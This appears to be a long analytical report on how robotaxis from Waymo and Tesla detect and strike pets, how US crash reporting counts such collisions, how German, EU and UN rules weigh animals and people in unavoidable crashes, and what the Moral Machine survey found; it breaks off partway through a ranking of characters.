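A car can't wait indefinitely, but it can pull away slowly. The axles of this model, a Jaguar I-Pace, are about 3 metres apart. If the car accelerated steadily to 8 km/h over that distance, its rear wheel took about 2.7 seconds to reach where the front wheel had been. At 1 km/h it would have taken about 11 seconds, long enough for most cats to get out.

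*The Death of KitKat*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, argues that automated cars perform very well at motorway speeds but badly in the last two feet beside a kerb, where little is predictable. People as well as pets use that space. Cummings said that the cars cannot detect any person or animal that falls underneath. If she is right that they also stop tracking it at once, a toddler who crawled under the bumper would be in the same danger as KitKat, even if the software gave far more weight to people than to cats.

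### The dog of 30 November

Five weeks later another Waymo hit a dog in San Francisco. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025) states that the car was travelling north at 8.17 p.m. when its front right side struck "a domestic animal" in its lane. The recorded speed was 32 km/h. KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* quotes Waymo describing a small, unleashed dog. Barna later confirmed the dog had died.

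A car at that speed needs about 9.5 metres to stop, under the same assumptions as for Bendel's car. Waymo's report omits how far away the dog was when it came into view and whether the car braked. Without these facts, nobody can tell whether the car failed to detect the dog, detected it too late, or had no chance to avoid it.

A father riding home with his family described the collision on Reddit. His children were crying and his wife was screaming. He tapped at the screen, which showed something like "Thank you", but couldn't find a way to stop the car, and it drove a few more blocks to their home. He doubted that a human driver would have avoided the dog, but was sure that one would have reacted to the bump and the screaming passengers. He suggested that Waymo's cars should detect screams and check on the people inside.

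Like Brigman, he had information that the car lacked and no quick way to enter it. An animal that survives the first impact may need help within minutes, and a driver who stops can provide it.

### Tesla's closing time

Tesla's problem is detecting the animal in the first place. On 3 October 2026, Musk announced that the company's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. According to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, Musk said they would not run later mainly to avoid running over pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

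The closing time has moved several times:

| Period | Closing time in Austin |
|---|---|
| June 2025 (launch) | Midnight |
| Before the cut in August 2026 | 2 a.m. |
| From August 2026 | 10 p.m. |
| From 3 October 2026 | 11 p.m. |
| Reported on 17 October 2026 | Midnight |
| Reported on 23 October 2026 | 1 a.m. |

*特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时* (AI唱反调, 2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that Tesla did not explain the August cut. The cut came a month before Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, promised service around the clock in "the next month or so". The last two rows come from two articles by Rockweew on a Brazilian technology site, *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* and *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1* (both 2026).

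An earlier closing time can spare pets by keeping robotaxis off the road for more of the night, though 10 p.m. is a strange cutoff if pets are the reason. Tangermann (2026) points out in *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night* that the sun was setting just after 7 p.m. in Austin, so the streets were no darker at 11 than at 10. Closing at 10 left nearly three hours of driving in the dark, and closing at 1 a.m. leaves about six. If the risk per hour stayed the same, the later time would roughly double the number of pets hit.

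Closing early is expensive because a parked robotaxi earns nothing. Running 24 hours a day instead of 16 would increase capacity by half. If Musk's explanation is complete, Tesla was giving up a good deal of income to protect kittens, a larger sacrifice than any other carmaker in this report has made for small animals. He may have had other reasons, and may have mentioned kittens because they are a less alarming subject for an announcement. A camera that misses a grey kitten on a dark road may also miss a person in dark clothes lying there, and NHTSA is investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility.

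*Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'* (Price, 2026) reported on 12 October that Musk was attacking Waymo's record and promoting an update to help Tesla's cars detect animals at night. *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis 'pet destroyers'* (Ghanamma, 2026), a repost of a Daily Mail story, adds that Musk said Tesla had solved the problem and would send the update to its cars. He gave no date for the update and no figures on how many animals the cameras now detect. The later closing times suggest Tesla has become more confident, but they don't measure what its cameras miss.

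### Cameras and lasers

A camera can pick out an object only if the object looks different from the background. Headlights help less than one might expect, because they light up the road as well as a kitten on it.

Suppose that in one short exposure each pixel collects 100 photons from the road and 110 from a kitten. (These numbers are invented.) Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages 100 typically varies by its square root, which is 10. The difference between kitten and road is then no larger than the noise. If the kitten covers 100 pixels, though, software can add them together:

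11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 photons, against a typical variation of 100.

Potter quotes Musk's reply to his critics that cameras see very well in the dark when AI does "the photon count". This could reasonably mean that the kitten now stands out clearly.

The method becomes less reliable with distance. A kitten that covers 100 pixels at 10 metres covers only four at 50 metres, where the difference is 40 photons and the typical variation is 20. In an image with millions of pixels, chance produces many patches like that, so a car that braked for each of them would brake constantly. Cracks filled with tar, which Musk also mentioned, differ from the road in brightness just as a kitten does. If the fur and the tarmac are equally bright, counting more photons doesn't help.

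Lidar, the laser sensor that Waymo uses, sends out its own pulses of light and times the echoes. An echo from 30 metres away returns after 200 billionths of a second, and the software turns these delays into a three-dimensional map. A kitten shows up as a bump on the road, regardless of the street lighting or whether its fur matches the tarmac. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, argues that lidar and radar already handle the problem Musk described.

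Small animals are harder to recognise with lidar than large ones. If the beams are a tenth of a degree apart, they land about 5 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and a kitten 25 centimetres long and 15 high reflects about 15 of them. At 60 metres it reflects only three or four. The software must then distinguish a kitten from a crumpled paper bag using those few points, and a camera is useful for this.

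Waymo's newest cars have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*). Tesla has never sold a car with lidar, and it dropped radar in 2021 and ultrasonic parking sensors in 2022. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019, and has since argued that extra sensors make a car less safe because their readings can conflict. Conflicts are a problem because the software has to determine which reading to use. But they are also useful, because the car can slow down when, for example, the camera shows empty tarmac and the lidar shows a bump.

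Cost is a weaker objection than it was in 2019. Potter reports that the carmaker Rivian now puts the price of lidar at a few hundred dollars per vehicle.

### Waymo's animal collisions

Waymo reported at least nine crashes with animals between July 2025 and July 2026, six of them with domestic animals, according to the Daily Mail's count of NHTSA's data. These are seven of the reports:

| Date | Place and time | Speed | Animal | Waymo's description |
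|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Austin, 2.45 a.m. | 26 km/h | Domestic animal | Came out from in front of a parked vehicle |
| September 2025 | Austin, 11.34 p.m. | 42 km/h | Apparently a cat | Came out from behind a parked vehicle |
| October 2025 | San Francisco, 11.40 p.m. | 8 km/h | Cat (KitKat) | Moved under the stopped car |
| November 2025 | San Francisco, 8.17 p.m. | 32 km/h | Dog | Was in the car's lane |
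| May 2026 | Burlingame, 1.03 a.m. | 77 km/h | Deer | Ran into the road |
| May 2026 | Los Angeles, 1.15 p.m. | 45 km/h | Domestic animal | Ran into the road; the car slowed |
| June 2026 | San Francisco, 11.18 p.m. | 26 km/h | Dog | Came out between parked cars; the car slowed and steered left |

Five of the six collisions with pets happened after dark, although all these cars had lidar. Four happened between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., when a fleet with Tesla's early October hours would have been parked. Cats also roam more at night, so this doesn't prove that darkness caused the collisions.

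Parked vehicles are a better explanation for three of the six. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-11698* (2025) and *Report 30270-11840* (2025), the car was on a narrow road with vehicles parked on both sides. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-15403* (2026), a dog with a trailing leash stepped out between two parked cars. Neither cameras nor lidar can see through a parked van. A car travelling at 42 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time for a cat that appears 5 metres ahead.

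Driving more slowly could give a car time to stop for an animal that runs into the road. To stop within 5 metres, it would have to pass parked vehicles at no more than about 21 km/h. Few passengers would accept that on every residential street for the sake of cats, but the same speed would also protect a child who ran out after a ball. When an operator sets a speed for such streets, it decides how much risk to impose on both children and cats, long before any classifier has to tell them apart.

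Tesla reported one collision with an animal in the same period. According to *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, a Tesla Model Y hit a dog that ran into the road in Austin in September 2025. The dog ran off, apparently unhurt. The Daily Mail adds that the car had a human supervisor.

### What the agency counts

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) determines which crashes reach the database. A company must report within five days if a car strikes a "vulnerable road user", which the order defines as a person. Crashes that harm animals are instead covered by the rule on property damage, which requires the operator of an automated car to file a monthly report if the damage exceeds $1,000, or a lower amount if no other vehicle was involved. Because a pet is somebody's property, the summary of the report on the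 dog that died in November reads "Property Damage. No Injured Reported".

Because a raccoon belongs to nobody, the order doesn't seem to require a report if a robotaxi kills one without damaging itself or anything else. The Burlingame deer is in the database because the collision damaged the car so badly that it had to be towed, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-15249* (2026). The data therefore cover pets better than wildlife, and large wild animals better than small ones.

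The rules are looser for cars that assist a driver who must stay attentive, including Teslas that customers drive with Full Self-Driving software. NHTSA requires a report on those cars only if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car strikes a person outside a vehicle, so one of them can kill a dog without anyone having to report it. A robotaxi with a supervisor on board still falls under the stricter rules, which is presumably why the Austin dog appears in the data.

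Companies also only have to report the crashes they know about. A car whose sensors miss a kitten may not register the bump either, so the fleet that is worst at detecting small animals could report the fewest crashes with them. Even a reported crash can be hard to interpret because companies may ask NHTSA to keep the description confidential, a practice that Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* criticizes.

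### Why nine is not worse than one

Musk's phrase "pet destroyers" encourages a comparison between nine collisions and one, but NHTSA advises caution when comparing companies. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an article from IIHS, an American insurers' research institute.

Waymo's fleet is much larger than Tesla's. NHTSA (2026) put it at about 3,067 vehicles in January, when it opened an investigation into a Waymo that had struck a child near a school. By October it was about 4,000. Estimates of Tesla's fleet vary widely depending on what they include. Popa reported about 17 cars running in Austin in August, the Chinese commentary reported 420 on a Texas register in September, and Rockweew gave about 300 in October.

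Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles by July 2026. If 3,000 Waymos each drove 100 miles a day for a year (the daily figure is a guess), they would have covered about 110 million miles and had one reported animal collision every 12 million miles. At that rate, Tesla could have expected 0.03 collisions in its 380,000 miles.

So even a perfect record would prove very little. A fleet that hit an animal every 127,000 miles, nearly 100 times as often as the assumed Waymo rate, would still have about a 5% chance of covering 380,000 miles without hitting any. The one collision Tesla reported is no better evidence against the company, since a fleet could hit one dog by chance.

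The choice of dates also matters when the numbers are this small. A Waymo hit a domestic animal in Phoenix in May 2025, according to an earlier report to NHTSA. A count that started two months sooner would have included it.

Comparing Waymo with human drivers is harder still. San Francisco does not track how many animals cars kill, but a spokeswoman for the city's animal control agency put the number in the hundreds each year, in The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025). If the true number is 300 and Waymo's cars hit three pets there in a year, Waymo does better than human drivers only if its cars cover more than about 1% of the miles driven in the city. But the two figures may not be comparable, because the city's estimate could include wild animals, which Waymo seldom has to report, and leaves out animals that crawl away and die without being found.

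The spokeswoman also said that the agency's cooler held the bodies of 12 cats that had probably been hit by cars in recent weeks. None of them had a shrine like KitKat's, where somebody had put up a sign to point out that human drivers killed 42 people in the city the year before. (The city counted 43.) The anger over KitKat's death reflected how many people knew him and the fact that no human was driving. If Waymo responds to public anger, it has a stronger incentive to protect the pets that people love than strays or raccoons.

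### The unpublished rule

Waymo's crash reports show that its cars react to animals. In Los Angeles, a car "slowed to yield" (NHTSA, *Report 30270-15002*, 2026), and in an earlier case, a car braked heavily for a small dog that ran out between parked cars (NHTSA). In May 2023, a Waymo killed a dog in San Francisco. The company said that the system had identified the dog correctly but could not avoid it (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'*). The human safety driver never saw the dog, according to CarExpert.

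Braking for an animal does not always spare it. A report to NHTSA describes a Waymo that began to brake for a dog, after which its test driver took over and kept braking. The driver behind swerved, hit the Waymo and then struck the dog, which left the scene. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's software checks for tailgating cars before braking, as Bendel wanted.

It is also unknown whether the software brakes as hard for a cat as for a dog, what level of detection confidence it requires before braking for either, or how much risk to its passengers it allows to avoid one. A Waymo in Phoenix drove into a dog that was lying motionless in its lane in December 2024, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-9569*. The software may have failed to detect the dog, or it may have detected a low, still object and classed it as debris that was safe to drive over. These would be very different faults,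 and the report doesn't distinguish between them.

Crash reports can't supply the missing weights because they leave out every animal a car avoided. To work out the threshold, an outsider would also need to know how often the cars stop for cats and how often for paper bags.

Tesla may have no written rule to publish. The Chinese commentary describes its software as a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands, with about 10 billion parameters in the latest version. Engineers can train such a network to avoid kittens without entering a value for a kitten's life. The car's driving would still give some weight to kittens and to people, but even Tesla's engineers would have to test the car to find out how much.

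## What the law says about animals and people in a crash

Waymo and Tesla do not publish how much weight their software gives a cat or a pedestrian. German law limits those weights. Its rules originated with an ethics commission that started work in 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the country's constitutional court. The commission, which included engineers, philosophers and clergy, published 20 rules for automated driving in 2017.

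### The commission's rules

When a dangerous situation is unavoidable, one rule requires the software to accept harm to animals or property if this can prevent injury to a person. People have strict priority, so the rule covers even slight injuries. Taken literally, it requires a car to run over a dog if the alternative is a sprained wrist for its passenger.

Another rule bars the software from distinguishing between people in an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The car may still treat a dog differently from a person.

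The same rule forbids "offsetting" victims, which means accepting one person's death to save others. But under that rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These two provisions are hard to reconcile, because a car that steers towards the smaller of two groups reduces the number of injuries by offsetting victims.

When engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be in front of the car, so the commission thought a rule written then could be compatible with human dignity if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. It did not apply this reasoning to an actual crash, where the car would be choosing one of the people in front of it to die for the rest.

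Suppose a car's brakes fail on a street with three pedestrians on the left and one on the right. If the car keeps to its lane, it is equally likely to hit either group, so it kills two people on average and each of the four has a 50% risk. If it always steers towards the smaller group, it kills one person. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four then has a 25% risk, so they would choose this rule in advance.

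But people are not equally likely to be the one on their own. Someone who is alone in a share p of these situations, and in the group of three in the rest, has a risk of death of p under the counting rule and 50% under the rule of keeping to the lane. Under the counting rule, a child who walks to school with friends and is alone 10% of the time therefore has a 10% risk, while a widower who is alone 90% of the time has a 90% risk. The counting rule lowers the average risk, but it fails the commission's condition because it does not lower everyone's risk equally. It shifts danger to solitary people even though it doesn't use any personal feature.

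Slower driving, earlier braking and better sensors also reduce injuries, and they do not require choosing a victim. The commission's permission clearly covers these measures, but its members could not agree on what else it covers and recommended more research.

Under the rule's last sentence, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not, so a car may not mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save its passengers.

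### The act of 2021

Germany turned part of this into law in July 2021. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes the Autonomous Driving Act as the first comprehensive attempt by any country to regulate self-driving cars on public roads. The Act covers vehicles that drive themselves within a defined area. A human technical supervisor can remotely switch off such a vehicle or approve a manoeuvre. But a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second, so the supervisor is unlikely to be much help in the last moments before a crash, and the software has to contain the rule beforehand.

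The act therefore requires each vehicle to have an accident avoidance system. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, quote and translate its two main rules for unavoidable harm. (Lütge had been a member of the commission.)

The first rule applies when the car must harm one legal interest or another, such as a person's body or somebody's property. The system must consider the importance of each interest, "with the protection of human life having the highest priority". The second rule applies when human lives are at risk whatever the car does. In that case, the system may not give anyone further weight based on personal characteristics.

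The commission put every personal injury above every animal, whereas the act puts only human life at the top and leaves everything below it to a weighing of interests. If a car can save a dog by braking so hard that the passenger bruises a shoulder, the commission's rule requires it to drive on. Under the act, a manufacturer could argue that the dog matters more than the bruise. That argument is at least defensible, because animal protection has been an aim of Germany's constitution since 2002, but the act gives no figures for weighing the two.

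The priority for human life also needs a cut-off below which a risk to people counts as zero. The act does not set one, so manufacturers have to choose it, and their choice determines how often their cars will brake for animals.

The act also omits much of what the commission wrote about people. The two rules mention neither offsetting nor the number of people at risk, and they don't give bystanders special protection. Kriebitz and colleagues note that the act is less detailed on unavoidable crashes than the commission's report, and they regard the act as a first, cautious step that parliament will later have to amend.

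### What a personal characteristic is

The act does not define "personal characteristics". Age and sex are obvious examples, and the commission named both. Other cases are harder.

Physical constitution affects a person's chance of surviving a collision. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians, and the impact would have a 10% chance of killing a 30-year-old and a 30% chance of killing an 80-year-old (these numbers are invented). A designer who values both lives equally and wants as few deaths as possible would steer the car towards the younger person. The car would still be choosing its victim by age, which the act appears to forbid. To comply, the software would have to treat both as equally likely to die, even if its makers know they aren't. The ban can therefore lead to more deaths, but it guarantees that no car will steer towards someone because they are young and healthy.

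German traffic law also requires drivers to pay attention to age. They must slow down and be ready to brake near children, older people and people who need help. A self-driving car that follows this rule has to identify children. This doesn't conflict with the act, because its ban applies only when lives are at risk whatever the car does. But when such a crash begins, the software may already have labelled someone as a child, and only the ban stops the car from using that label.

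Kriebitz and colleagues ask whether breaking a traffic rule is a personal characteristic. In their example, a car must hit either a jaywalker or someone obeying the law, a choice that the Moral Machine survey also put to the public. They doubt that obeying the law at a given moment is comparable to age, gender or ethnicity, but the legislation doesn't settle the question.

There is a case for treating jaywalking differently from age because, unlike age, it is a choice. The jaywalker also helped to create the danger, and it seems unfair for somebody waiting on the pavement to be harmed as a result. The commission's protection of bystanders supports this view.

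A German pedestrian who crosses at red normally faces a fine of a few euros, so a car that aimed at jaywalkers would in effect impose the death penalty for a minor offence. The person may also have had a good reason. A child chasing a ball and a woman running to help somebody who has fallen break the same rule as an adult who can't be bothered to wait. A camera that records someone crossing at red can hardly determine why they are doing it.

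A car can often avoid choosing whom to hit by braking in its own lane. It might still hit a jaywalker in that lane, but not because the software gave the jaywalker's life less weight. It would follow the same path if that person were crossing legally. This protects the person on the pavement without a rule about who deserves protection. It doesn't help if both people are in the road and the car has to steer towards one of them.

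### Whether a car may count people

Lawyers disagree about whether a car's path may depend on how many people are at risk. Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the act follows Kant's view that nobody may be used merely as a means to save others. They base this on the commission's views and on rulings of Germany's constitutional court. In the best-known ruling, from 2006, the court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. It held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects. Kriebitz and colleagues still want the public sector to provide a clear statement in law, since developers need to know what to program.

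Kirchmair, a legal scholar at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, argues the opposite. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to kill people intentionally, but it also obliges them to protect life. States don't have to ban road traffic because it is dangerous, but they must take reasonable precautions, such as limiting drivers' blood alcohol. Kirchmair concludes that a state must allow self-driving cars if they work and make roads much safer, and that the same duty makes it important to minimise harm in a crash. That might even extend to offsetting human lives. In his view, a state that ignores the technical possibility of saving as many people as possible is also letting people die.

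He thinks the commission misunderstood some of its own examples. In 1951 the German criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a freight wagon racing downhill towards a crowded passenger train. A railway official diverts the wagon onto a siding, where it kills three workers, as he knew it would. The commission treated this as the German version of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether it is right to divert a runaway tram from a larger group to a smaller one.

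According to Kirchmair, Welzel was instead asking whether a court should punish the official afterwards. Josef Kohler, another German lawyer, had asked much the same question in 1915 about a driver who can no longer stop and can only choose whom to hit. A court may decide not to punish someone who had a second to react, without approving of what that person did. But an engineer can learn very little from a court's leniency towards a panicking driver, because the engineer has months to write the rule and cannot use panic to excuse a bad one. Kirchmair writes that society now has to make such decisions "in cold blood".

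This weakens the use of old criminal cases on both sides, since they don't show whether a car may count people. The plane ruling is closer because it concerned a rule written in advance, but Kirchmair considers hijackings fundamentally different and of little help. One difference is that the passengers on a hijacked plane are already identifiable when the order to fire comes, whereas a car's programmer has no particular victim in mind.

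Kirchmair's argument has a gap, though. A duty to take reasonable precautions is a good reason to require better brakes, but a weaker reason to direct a car at somebody it would otherwise have missed, because that person can appeal to the same Article 2. A widower who usually walks alone would have particular reason to object, since the rule would put him in more danger to protect people who walk with others.

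The two sides agree that carmakers should not decide whom to harm. Kirchmair cites a Mercedes representative who announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of that of others, such as pedestrians. Kirchmair argues that the law must stop companies from making such choices. But if an act does not mention numbers, manufacturers can choose whether their cars take into account how many people are at risk, and claim to comply either way.

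Kirchmair concedes that self-driving cars will rarely face trolley problems, but points out that millions of cars driving enormous distances will eventually meet even the strangest situations. He also raises the more ordinary question of how likely a collision may be before a manoeuvre becomes unacceptable, which the act's rules on unavoidable harm do not answer.

### The European Union's regulation

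The European Union adopted similar rules a year after Germany, in Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. Like Germany's rules, the regulation bans automated driving systems from weighting people by their personal characteristics when human lives are at risk whatever the car does.

The regulation also forbids the car to put the lives of people outside it below the lives of those inside, a point that the German provisions do not mention. This rules out the priority that the Mercedes representative described. The regulation doesn't settle whether the car may consider how many people are at risk, so a car with one passenger that is heading for three pedestrians raises the same dispute under EU law as under German law.

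Manufacturers also have to document their systems, and the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires them to demonstrate that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to "vehicle occupants and other road users". A dog in the road is relevant to this test if it could cause a crash that injures somebody. The risk to the dog itself is relevant only if a dog is a road user.

### Human drivers and small animals

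German law already forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason when someone is following. Courts have generally held that a small animal such as a squirrel or a hedgehog is not a compelling reason, but a deer or a wild boar usually is, because hitting it would endanger the people in the car. A driver who brakes hard for a squirrel may have to pay part of the damage if the car behind hits them. The driver behind usually pays the larger part, for following too closely or reacting too late.

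The courts do not forbid braking for hedgehogs, and a driver can do so without endangering anybody when the road behind is empty. Similarly, Bendel wants a car that takes tailgating vehicles into account. The courts still distinguish between a squirrel and a boar on the basis of human safety. They give no weight to a hedgehog's status as a protected species or a boar's capacity to suffer.

A self-driving car could follow the courts' approach more consistently than a person, because it does not brake by reflex. Many drivers who brake for a squirrel have no time to consider the traffic behind them.

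### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules come in two versions because two treaties govern such standards. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States.

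UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main requirements. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor them once they are on the road. Each car must record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. Otherwise it enters into force when the six months end, which fits the January 2027 date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

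The rules are less specific than the German act. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the March draft of the technical regulation. The system must not cause a collision, must detect and respond to objects and events relevant to driving, and, when it cannot avoid a collision, must "aim to mitigate its severity". The last requirement doesn't specify whose harm counts toward severity. Sidley adds that the draft sets no measurable performance requirements and doesn't prescribe a particular technology. A manufacturer must instead write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough.

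If a term is defined to cover only people, a safety case can be complete even if it omits how often the car kills cats.

### Animals as road users

In May 2026, a month before the vote, experts met to finish the texts. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with how new technology affects animals, proposed that the definition of "other road user" include animals. The session report is on the page *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

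The experts pointed out that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving. One of its annexes lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. But some called the definition critical and asked, for example, whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the proposal to a meeting in Brussels in July, so the forum voted on the rules in June before the question was settled.

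The proposals for July concerned a different text, a guidance document that helps manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules and decide what evidence to provide. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises the proposal on road users, and GlobalAutoRegs also summarises two related proposals.

| Part of the guidance | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Meaning of "other road user" | Include sentient beings, such as children and animals, that may be in a car's path but cannot be expected to react predictably |
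| Examples of driving situations and test scenarios | Add animals and other road users to the pedestrians already there |
| Examples of safety-relevant objects | Add animals and children in the road, beside it or under the vehicle |

The proposal on road users distinguishes people who use the road intentionally and know the traffic rules from sentient beings that might be in the way but don't know the rules or understand a car's signals. A safety case would have to cover both groups and allow for the less predictable behaviour of children and animals wherever the car is likely to meet them.

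Putting children in the same class as animals is about predicting their behaviour and does not lower the weight given to a child. An adult at the kerb who notices an indicator light will probably wait, but a four-year-old or a dog may not. A car that assumed every road user understood its signals would be dangerous to both children and animals.

The words "under the vehicle" would cover a case like KitKat's. A manufacturer would have to explain how its car avoids driving off with an animal or a child underneath. Since the same precautions would protect both, a regulator could support this proposal without giving any weight to the welfare of cats.

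### After the July meeting

The meeting took place in Brussels from 14 to 17 July. According to the summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, the participants dealt with nearly 60 requests to change the guidance and accepted many of them. The summaries list several subjects, such as problem reporting and safety management, but do not mention animals. Since the list is only a selection, this doesn't mean that the participants rejected the proposals.

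In September the responsible UN working party sent a revised guidance document to the forum for discussion in November. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as its possible adoption date. The version submitted on 13 November covers definitions, according to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, but the summary does not include its definition of "other road user".

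Experts met again in Sydney in October to plan the next phase of the work. The summaries of their papers on GlobalAutoRegs cover topics such as remote support, warning signals and how to switch the system off, but none mentions animals. A new working group holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose changes to the regulations themselves. As of early December, there is no public sign that animals have become road users under the UN rules, but either the guidance or a later amendment could still include them.

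In one of the Sydney papers, which could affect any rule about weights, Japan proposed a way to deal with systems in which a single AI model does all the driving. Among the concerns, Japan listed the difficulty of finding out how such a model reaches its decisions. To enforce a ban on using personal characteristics, an authority would have to test how such a car behaves towards people of different ages.

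### What would change for the animal

A car already has to respond to objects that matter for driving, and some animals are such objects. The difference lies in the reason for avoiding them. If a car weighing 2,000 kilograms hits an elk of 400 kilograms at 50 km/h and the two move on together, the car slows by

50 × 400 ÷ 2,400 = about 8 km/h

in an instant, and the elk may come through the windscreen. If it hits a cat of 4 kilograms, it slows by about 0.1 km/h, and the passengers may not notice. A safety case that considers only harm to people has good reason to include the elk and almost none to include the cat, unless swerving or hard braking for the cat could cause a crash.

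If the cat is a road user, its death is itself a harm that the safety case has to address. The manufacturer would need evidence of how well the car detects cats and how often it hits them, and would have to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. Robotaxi companies can currently keep such figures private.

Even if animals counted as road users, a reasonable risk to a cat could be far greater than a reasonable risk to a person. The proposal on road users sets no figure for either. But a rule that protects "other road users" without ranking them would be unclear if a car had to hit either an animal or a person. The German act avoids this problem by giving human life the highest priority. Anyone who wants the UN definition to include animals has good reason to propose a similar sentence, if only to reassure the experts who think the definition is critical.

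The proposed guidance uses the word "sentient", which raises the question of whether it covers insects. Scientists disagree about whether insects can feel anything, and a vehicle authority is poorly placed to settle the matter. Bendel exempted insects from his car's rules because braking for them would bring traffic to a halt, and regulators could do the same without deciding whether insects are sentient.

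The UN rules may also set a limit, because they compare the system with a competent and careful human driver. One proposal from July would have manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, taking national differences into account. A careful driver brakes for a cat when the road behind is clear, but not for a wasp. In Germany, such a driver would also avoid an emergency stop for a squirrel when a lorry is close behind. Applied this way, the standard would give cats and hedgehogs some protection and insects none. It would also carry over human drivers' habits, including their willingness to do more for animals they find appealing.

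Road-user status might also affect what companies report. If the UN's reporting rules counted collisions with road users, and animals counted as road users, authorities that also knew how many miles each company's cars had driven could compare how often they hit cats and dogs. American crash records count a pet's death as property damage. Under German civil law, animals are not things, but the rules on things apply to them unless another law provides otherwise.

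## The Moral Machine survey and its ranking of lives

German law forbids self-driving cars to weigh people by personal characteristics in an unavoidable crash, but many people did so when researchers asked the public to choose victims. The largest collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part.

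### Two outcomes and no brakes

Each dilemma on the website shows a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby in a stroller, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor must choose one of the two outcomes, with no option to toss a coin or to say that the difference between the victims should not matter.

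A session consists of 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test six factors twice each: species, age, sex, fitness, social status and the number of characters. In every dilemma, the software also varies three more factors at random. These are whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. (*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) applies the same nine factors to language models.)

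To separate the factors, the team used conjoint analysis, a method for working out how much each feature of an option affects people's choices. Take age. Out of every 1,000 choices between a young group and an elderly one, visitors spared the young about 745 times and the elderly about 255 times. The effect of age is the difference between the two shares:

0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49.

In some of these dilemmas the young group was jaywalking, and in others the car had to swerve to spare it. The software assigned such details at random, so their effects cancel out over millions of choices.

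Visitors' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They had weaker preferences for sparing people who cross legally, people of higher status, the fit, women and pedestrians. They had only a slight preference for letting the car stay on course, with an effect of 0.06, which means they chose that outcome about 53% of the time.

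These figures depend partly on how the team built the dilemmas. At first, the website always set younger characters against older ones. The team later added a small share of dilemmas between similar groups, such as young against young, but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues expect that the effects of species, age, sex, fitness and status would halve if those dilemmas had equal weight in the data. The figure of 0.49 therefore describes this set of questions, and an engineer could not program it into a car as the moral weight of youth.

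The preference for more lives is also narrower than it sounds. To test it, the software put the same characters on both sides and then added extra ones, sometimes including a cat, to one side. A visitor might choose between a man alone and a man with a girl. Sparing the larger group does not show that the visitor would kill one child to save two pensioners.

### A dog above a criminal

The team also ranked individual characters. They took the random dilemmas in which a character stood alone, and compared how often visitors spared it with how often they spared a lone adult man or woman. From most to least spared, the order was:

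1. Baby in a stroller, girl, boy, pregnant woman
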